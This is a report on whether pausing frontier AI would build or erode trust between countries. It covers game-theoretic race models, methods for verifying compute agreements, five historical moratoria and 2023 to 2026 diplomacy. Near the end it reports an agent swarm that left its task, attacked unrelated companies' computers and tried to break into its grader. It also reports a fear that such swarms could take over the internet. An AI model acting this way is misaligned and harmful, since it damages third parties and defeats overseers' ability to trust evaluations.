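When two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), their choices depend on how the harm from losing control compares with the value of a safe win. If the harm is less than about 1.6 times that value, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times, each would pause even if the other raced. Between these thresholds they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure whether a sprint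 would succeed has less reason to try it.

The results change when one state is ahead. If its lead gives it an 88 percent chance of winning, it does best to pause once C passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Between these two values, opponents of a unilateral pause are right that the rival would keep racing, but the leader would still be better off pausing. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7, perhaps by guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits, would lower the follower's threshold to about 2.2.

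In the model, a state that chooses a moratorium can still win, so the choice resembles slow and perfectly safe development more than a halt. In a real halt, neither state would get the prize while the halt lasted.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but none measures how a government weighs losing control against winning the race. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

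### Why a worse catastrophe may not stop a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, and the worked example shows why. If the rival is already racing, a state faces the loss −qD whether it races or holds back, so the loss cancels out and racing is better by (1 − q)V/2 however bad the catastrophe would be. In Tan's model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms winner and loser alike. Making the catastrophe worse therefore deters nobody and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment or to give the loser part of the prize.

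As Tan points out, Abraham and colleagues model the decision before a race begins, while Tan starts with a race already under way. The example includes both results, with one equilibrium where both states hold back and another where both race. The practical disagreement is over whether governments can still move together from racing to holding back.

Tan's result also requires that a second racer add little danger. In the worked example, if one racer created a 30 percent risk and two created more than 53 percent, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

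*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone loses security by definition. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so it describes only governments that care about nothing but relative power.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI, where the leader can reduce the danger by its own efforts. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the top speed of AI development. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible whenever the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink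 at rate β with its rival's.

In the simplest version, disaster strikes at a constant rate λ while AI is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these cutoffs, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research nearly keeps up with development, at g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Better safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies give up less by waiting for it.

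Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that develops models internally before releasing them can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between development and release is short enough. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks from misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

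### How long a joint pause could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two countries would keep an agreement to pause. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer discoveries left to borrow, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If the follower's own research closes a constant amount a of the gap each month, and borrowing closes a constant share δ of whatever gap remains, then closing an initial gap G takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

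But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more of it. The time the project needs to catch up falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. The leader has to discover the project and restart its own work within that time.

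Gan then compares the cost of deterring cheating with what the countries would pay. Before monitoring costs, each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully, 1 from an open race, and 0.6 from waiting while the other cheats. Inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of m per month, so they catch it within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and both return to the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.056.

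Both conditions can hold only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond. In the example, that is true until month 18.9 of the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. At that point, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement.

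The limit also falls to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. It rises to month 25.5 if the follower has to match the leader's safety research, because cooperation is then safer and worth more. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and there would be no agreement at the original monitoring cost. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore depend heavily on how close they are, which the two sides dispute.

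Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Deterrence here also means only that cheating is just short of worthwhile. At that point cheating would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and a government that would not accept those odds would need more monitoring.

Greater danger can even make agreement harder. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, the leader at first prefers staying paused to restarting a deadly race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, so monitoring cannot deter anyone. Cooperation becomes possible only at month 6.1, after safety research has made a race easier to survive, and remains possible until month 10.4.

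### Why one-sided safety measures can raise global risk

Gan also examines safety rules that only the leader adopts. When both countries race at full speed in this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent, with 67 points coming from the leader's AI and 13 from the follower's. One rule slows the leader whenever the monthly risk from its AI reaches a ceiling. Without a follower, this rule would cut the risk from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower still racing, it raises the global risk to 97 percent. Another rule, which requires the leader's researchers to work with models that are some months old, raises the global risk to 87 percent.

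Both rules slow the leader near the end of development, when its AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which learns about safety half as fast, time to catch up, so two very dangerous programs run side by side for longer.

But one-sided restraint does not always backfire in this model. If the leader pauses for the first 12 months and continues its safety research, the global risk falls to 29 percent. A 12-month pause by both countries lowers it only slightly more, to 27 percent. If the leader instead spreads the delay over the whole period, putting 5 percent of its computing power into capabilities research and 25 percent into safety research, the risk is 41 percent. In this scenario, the timing of the slowdown matters more than whether both countries take part.

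These figures hold only if the first country to finish makes the other's program harmless, for example by intervening against it. If both programs run to completion, the risk is 99 percent in a race, 94 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months, and 79 percent if both countries pause for two years.

### What inspectors would have to detect

Gan's model describes inspection only by how often it discovers violations and how much it costs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three things inspectors might have to establish: where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run, and whether the model a country submits for testing is the one it uses.

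Inspectors could track chips by counting them in data centers and installing cameras. These inspections could begin at once if governments granted access. Future chips might report their own location, but they would have to resist tampering by a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and easier to watch. Several small data centers may also be able to train a large model together.

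It is harder to tell what known chips are doing. A data center could log its work, and inspectors could rerun a sample in a facility both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow outside ones can still be used to answer users' questions, but it cannot efficiently join a large training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center and the outside world. That would provide evidence about declared computers but would not reveal undeclared ones.

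Few of these methods are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but inspection takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart expect most other methods to need years of development. An agreement with a time limit like Gan's could expire in that time, so governments would have to develop the methods before the pause began.

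*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying out verification methods on export controls, using remote video inspections and audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies sell. But Chinese officials would then first encounter these methods as part of an effort to deny China technology, which might make them slower to accept the methods in a joint agreement.

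A conditional pause would be even harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Under one treaty, they had to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. No comparable measurement would reveal a dangerous AI model before it did harm. Inspectors could therefore verify a limit on computing power more easily than a promise to stop when models become dangerous.

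### A draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that other powerful countries could join.

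The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations. Members would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and would approve and monitor those between 10^22 and that limit. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

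The members would also ban some research, including work on training methods that, by Carlsmith's estimate, steadily reduce the computing power a developer needs. Governments would check that this research had stopped by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and using their intelligence services.

This could also slow Gan's clock, since part of a secret project's advantage comes from better methods. But the draft lets members keep their chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that this might allow a country to break out quickly. Rebuilding might take a decade or more if members destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, but Scher and colleagues judged that a more permissive agreement better balanced costs and benefits.

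The agreement would create close diplomatic ties and an exchange of information about computing between the United States and China, but it would end joint research on more capable general-purpose AI. Members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders, could impose sanctions on them, and might disrupt their projects if milder measures failed. The paper accepts that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak secrets. It also says the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so it proposes starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

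### How far the models resemble governments

All these models assume that the players understand the game they are in. In the worked example, suppose one state believes q is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.3. The first expects 4 from racing alone, so it will race even if it is sure the other will hold back. The second would prefer a joint pause, but if it knows what the first believes, it will race as well. Sharing evidence about the danger could raise the first state's estimate enough to make a pause possible, but it could also lower the second's enough to rule one out.

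Real disagreements could be larger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that governments cannot count AI as they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may each conclude from the same evidence that they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, a model with two racers does not fit the current situation, and American racing might prompt China to race.

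The models of states also treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years, so it may choose policies that help it before the vote over ones that serve the country in the long run. The drawbacks of a pause would appear early, while its main benefit would be the absence of a disaster. A later government might abandon the agreement, and a rival that expected this would have less reason to join. Companies also have their own interests, and Gan does not model how they and their governments would influence each other.

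Agreement would probably be harder with more than two players. If a third state raced in the worked example, the other two would face the risk of catastrophe even if they both held back, so each would have less to lose by racing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest country would overtake them in a couple of years. This is why their draft puts so much pressure on countries outside the agreement.

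The models are also too pessimistic in leaving out repeated dealings. Governments that expect to deal with each other for decades can reward good behavior and punish cheating, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. But the models are too optimistic in leaving out the risk that inspections can expose military secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare for this reason, but Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses up.

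These models do not explain where trust comes from, which is their largest gap on the question of whether restraint drives countries apart. In the worked example at q = 0.3, a state should hold back if it is 70 percent sure of its rival's restraint, but race if it is 60 percent sure. A proposal to pause could raise or lower that confidence, and the models cannot predict which.

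## What earlier pauses and bans did to cooperation

The five earlier cases below offer some evidence on whether restraint builds or damages trust between countries: a pause in genetic research, a halt to nuclear tests, a ban on biological weapons, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the calls to stop editing human embryos. In each case, relations between countries were also changing for other reasons.

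### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms into what they called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium could end up carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked colleagues worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The committee could not check who complied. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalled that everyone observed the moratorium, but he could have known this only about research done openly.

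Some European biologists distrusted the moratorium, as opponents of an AI pause would expect. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, on a rumor that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop". The Americans already had interesting results, and people suspected that they would keep exploring the technique while the moratorium stopped others from taking it up. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), which leading scientists had founded partly to catch up with the United States, feared that Europe would fall further behind.

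Berg gave Europeans a share in the decision. He wrote that he "desperately" needed more organizers, particularly from Europe, and Sydney Brenner of Cambridge joined the committee. European governments helped pay for delegates' travel. When the conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, almost a third of the participants came from outside the United States. The participants agreed that the research should resume under safety rules.

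Cooperation then became closer. EMBO members attended the meetings at which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) drafted its guidelines, and in 1976 EMBO's advisory committee recommended those guidelines for Western Europe instead of writing its own. Britain had a separate system. In January 1978, American and European virologists met in Ascot, England, and proposed looser rules for work with most viruses. By the end of the year, the NIH had adopted the proposals with a few changes.

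The moratorium was only one reason for this. American and European biologists had been meeting at workshops for years, and Berg had described his planned experiments at one in Sicily in 1971. Rivalry also gave them a reason to cooperate, since EMBO wanted the same rules on both sides of the Atlantic so that nobody would be at a disadvantage. In 1977, French authorities approved a virus experiment in a moderate-risk laboratory while American rules still required the strictest kind, and the New York Times reported that Europeans were doing work that was barred in the United States. Such pressure can weaken safety rules that are still needed, but in this case the experts at Ascot concluded that copying viral DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than handling the virus. In EMBO's own later experiment, none of the spliced molecules tested was as infective as the viral DNA alone.

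### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. American officials dismissed the announcement as propaganda. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer, and the Soviet Union started again in September. By early November all three had stopped without signing an agreement, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

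With no inspections, each government relied on its own instruments. Scientists from both blocs had met that summer and agreed on a design for a network of monitoring stations. A few months later, the Americans presented new measurements suggesting that underground explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than the group had assumed. Soviet delegates at first refused to discuss the measurements. The joint technical work, which had begun well, turned into an argument over how many inspections each side would have to accept.

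France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced it would resume testing. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest ever, so it must have been preparing while the moratorium was in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test. In March 1962, President Kennedy said Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

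Yet in August 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That June, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The treaty needed no inspectors, because each side could detect such explosions from a distance. It did not cover underground tests, for which the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. France and China refused to sign, and the signatories carried out hundreds more tests underground.

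The moratorium therefore preceded both a breakdown and an agreement. The Berlin crisis helps explain the breakdown. The agreement followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, years of public alarm about fallout, and a widening quarrel between the Soviet Union and China. The Geneva talks probably helped too, since the final negotiations in Moscow took less than two weeks and dealt with issues that diplomats had argued over since 1958.

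### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet program

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed an international ban. The British draft covered research and provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, took effect in March 1975, and still has no verification system.

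At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program. The program came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The R Street Institute used this case to argue against an AI pause. The Soviets undoubtedly cheated, but the American decision to stop was probably not the main cause. The Soviet program dated from 1928, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons for expanding it.

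*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two of the people who pushed for the expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind. He reportedly said that the leadership would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, had to defend it to colleagues who thought it useless. Both men benefited if their superiors believed that the Americans were turning genetic engineering into weapons.

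Nixon's openness did not change that belief. Journalists watched the United States dispose of its weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories but complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet security officers told weapons scientists that the American program was continuing. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false.

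The United States had also encouraged the suspicion. Between November 1969 and 1971, a double agent working for the Americans passed Moscow false messages about a secret weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* suggests that the deception may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. After interviewing former officials, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected their decision.

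Relations suffered after a defector revealed the program in 1989. Over the next two years, senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times, but Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed. Russia promised in 1992 to open its military laboratories to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Joint research increased, however. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*, the United States began cooperative projects in the mid-1990s with former Soviet weapons centers, where thousands of scientists had lost their jobs or much of their work. The Soviet collapse and American money made those projects possible, and the treaty had little to do with them.

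Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge the Biological Weapons Convention a success because it has 188 member states and there has been no documented biological attack by one state on another in 50 years. But armies may have had little interest in such weapons anyway. The Nixon administration thought they had little military use, and Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States except for Alaska. The United States therefore lost little by stopping alone, but a country would lose more by stopping work alone on a technology that could decide wars.

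### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to exchange equipment, materials and scientific information for that purpose. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

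This was restraint in exchange for access, and access followed. The agency helped its members with reactors, medicine and farming, and most countries eventually joined the treaty. But in 1974, India, which had not joined, exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear sales. Treaty members without nuclear weapons have complained ever since that they gave up the bomb and still cannot buy some of the technology, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals.

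Nuclear inspections did not catch every violator. Iraq hid a weapons program until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which many countries accepted more intrusive inspections. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, cheated, and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Trade and routine contact between governments increased after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty did not create either. The United States had been exporting reactors since the 1950s. Many members could never have built a bomb, and others relied on American or Soviet protection. Still, exporters might have sold less without the treaty, because they would have had less assurance about how buyers would use the reactors.

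*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors as one of the clearest models for controlling advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the objections, including the International Atomic Energy Agency's trouble enforcing its rules and private actors' large role in AI. Some researchers expect several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency. Inspectors can often tell a power reactor from a bomb factory, but a single AI model may serve both a hospital and an army, so governments offering AI in exchange for restraint would have to decide which models were safe to share.

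### The calls to stop editing embryos

Heritable genome editing means altering sperm, eggs or embryos so that a child can pass the change on. In 2015, scientists who had heard that Chinese laboratories were editing human embryos published calls in *Science* and *Nature* to hold back. Portside's *Scientists Call for Halt to Human Genome Tinkering* lists Berg among the signatories of one call and notes that scientists from private companies made the other. That December, the organizers of a summit hosted by American, British and Chinese academies declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until safety and public support were clearer, but they had no way to enforce this.

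In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to protect them from HIV. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, again including Berg, called in Nature for a global moratorium. Instead of signing a treaty, each government would promise not to permit heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Other leading scientists preferred strict conditions for approval, partly because they doubted that anyone could say when a moratorium should end.

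No formal global moratorium followed, but the issue did not divide countries. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. The World Health Organization set up an international committee, which published recommendations in 2021. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that heritable editing is illegal in most countries and that a series of global summits, most recently in 2023, ended up opposing it. The question is still open in some places. In November 2026, South African universities reported on a national dialogue about whether the practice could become acceptable.

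Talks and shared advice increased, but the shock of the births may explain this better than the calls for a moratorium. Chinese officials also had a separate reason to punish the researcher, who had embarrassed them. The case doesn't show how a long joint halt would affect cooperation, because governments acted separately and most had never permitted the practice.

### How far AI resembles these cases

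| Case | Who held back | Outside checks | Cooperation afterwards | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Scientists, at American request | None | More | Older ties; desire for equal rules |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | None; each used its own instruments | Less in 1961, more in 1963 | Berlin and Cuban crises; fallout |
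| Biological weapons, from 1969 | The United States and Britain, then treaty members on paper | None | Less trust; more joint research after 1991 | Soviet politics; Soviet collapse |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Countries without them | International inspectors | More, within export limits | Alliances; earlier nuclear trade |
| Embryo editing, from 2015 | Scientists, then governments separately | None | More talks, no treaty | Shock at the 2018 births |

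A lack of inspections did not always lead to distrust. Nobody inspected biologists during their 1974 pause, and their cooperation grew. The Biological Weapons Convention also lacked inspections, which let the Soviet Union cheat for decades. The biologists expected to lose a few months' work by pausing, while Soviet generals and scientists stood to gain budgets and weapons by cheating. Five cases are too few to isolate the effect of these incentives, but the pattern fits the models in which a pause holds only if cheating brings no net gain.

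A few companies in two countries do most frontier AI work, so the number of actors is now closer to that in nuclear testing in 1958 than in biology. France showed that an outsider can unsettle even a small group. If computing power and better training methods make advanced models cheap to build, AI will become more like genetic engineering, which thousands of laboratories can do.

AI development is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere but easier to detect than a hidden germ laboratory, at least while training requires large data centers. Governments could begin by banning only what they can observe, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did. Its signatories then moved their nuclear tests underground, and AI developers might similarly shift their effort from large training runs to research on training methods, which the proposed inspections would mostly miss.

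The encouraging cases are least like AI in their military value. Armies had no need for gene-edited babies, and the United States and Britain still had nuclear weapons after they gave up biological ones. The superpowers agreed to stop atmospheric nuclear tests, which mattered to their armed forces, but they could keep improving their bombs through underground tests. A halt to frontier AI development would leave no similar alternative unless it exempted military work.

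The recombinant DNA rules also loosened because researchers could test the feared hazard directly, in mice and in cell cultures. Countries can more easily agree on when to end a pause if an experiment can settle the question. No one has yet designed a comparable experiment for the most serious risks of AI.

### How much money mattered at Asilomar

Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later disputes. He thought it had succeeded because the researchers raised the alarm themselves and acted before permanent opposition formed. Later controversies, he wrote, involved economic self-interest and deep ethical conflict. Portside quotes his 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves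 but commercial rivals rarely do. Cobb, a historian of genetics, agrees that large financial interests already make AI very hard to restrain.

Other historical work casts doubt on the idea that the biologists had little money at stake. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford filed a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race to copy the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new safety rules. Cobb says that Berg was horrified to learn of the patent shortly before the conference, and that if the news had come out, the scientists' restraint would have looked like a way to get rich.

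Commercial interest did not always undermine the rules, however. Imperiale and Casadevall note that companies without government funding followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local regulation around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there and did not hinder research. A more accurate version of Berg's point may be that the scientists agreed on rules before investors had much to lose. AI companies have already spent enormous sums, so they would have more to lose from the same agreement.

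The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that participants in the Asilomar conference who met again 25 years later thought it had succeeded only because it dealt with safety alone. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, says the organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda, although one working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against engineered ones. The Soviet Union had already begun to develop such weapons, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in the program. Scientists can therefore cooperate openly on laboratory safety while a government hides military work in the same field.

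Accounts also differ on how the episode affected trust at home. Berg believed that the moratorium won the public's confidence. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that scientists' habit of governing themselves, established at Asilomar, protected their freedom for a time but eventually produced "reactive distrust".

### Choosing the cases

Writers on both sides tend to pick the history that suits them. The R Street Institute mentioned the Soviet weapons program but not the test ban. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* presents recombinant DNA as a lesson in shaping AI before it shapes us. Each side could also have used the other's example. An opponent of pausing could cite the European rumors of a closed shop, and a supporter could point out that the biological weapons treaty failed after its drafters removed the inspections.

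The five cases here are not a fair sample either, because they are famous, and people remember Asilomar partly because the feared accidents never happened. A better test would include proposed pauses that nobody adopted and technologies that countries raced to develop without any attempt at restraint. Historians could then compare how much rivals trusted each other after holding back and after racing.

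## What happened when companies and governments proposed restraint, 2023 to 2026

Most proposals to slow AI since 2023 have failed, and histories of famous moratoria leave out such failures. Executives, diplomats and state newspapers reacted to the proposals publicly, often within days. The order of events can rule out some explanations. For example, a proposal cannot have caused a meeting that two governments had already planned. But the order of events cannot show what those governments would have done if nobody had suggested slowing down.

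### Four summits on AI

In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China signed even though the United States had tightened controls on chip sales to it two weeks earlier. But China was not part of a more practical agreement on the second day, when a smaller group of countries, mostly American allies, agreed with leading companies on testing new models.

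The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, went furthest toward restraint. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set limits on severe risks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those limits, which amounted to a conditional pause. Governments were more divided. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on such limits, but China did not.

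France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and gave investment, jobs and access at least as much attention as safety. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused to sign, and so did Britain, but for nearly the opposite reason. Britain said the text did not address national security enough and gave too little practical clarity on global governance.

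India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further toward development and access. Nearly 90 countries and international organizations endorsed a voluntary declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

The list of signatories grew as safety moved down the agenda, which fits the view that safety talk divides countries, but the hosts also invited more countries, and nearly every country at Bletchley had signed. Two of the leading AI countries did not sign in Paris, and one of them might have signed a text that said more about security. Countries had also reached broad agreement before the emphasis changed. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and another led by China,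 both without a vote. The New Delhi declaration did widen agreement, mostly because it required less of signatories. A government could endorse it while rejecting global governance, and so gave up very little by signing.

### Talks that began before the call to slow down

American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz.

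The second attempt began in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. The following week, the South China Morning Post reported that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. By July they reportedly planned to hold the first session in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the talks to start by defining basic terms such as "frontier model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

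The United States kept restricting access to its technology during the planning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected more American controls, which they said would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. Chinese commentators were therefore already publishing their suspicion of American motives two months before the best-known call to slow down, when Washington was offering only to talk.

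### The plan Amodei proposed in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the weekend of September 12. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He argued that that year's models were too weak to carry out cyberattacks or deceive people to any great extent, and compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

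Amodei had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone far outside its task. The agents attacked unrelated computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

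Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

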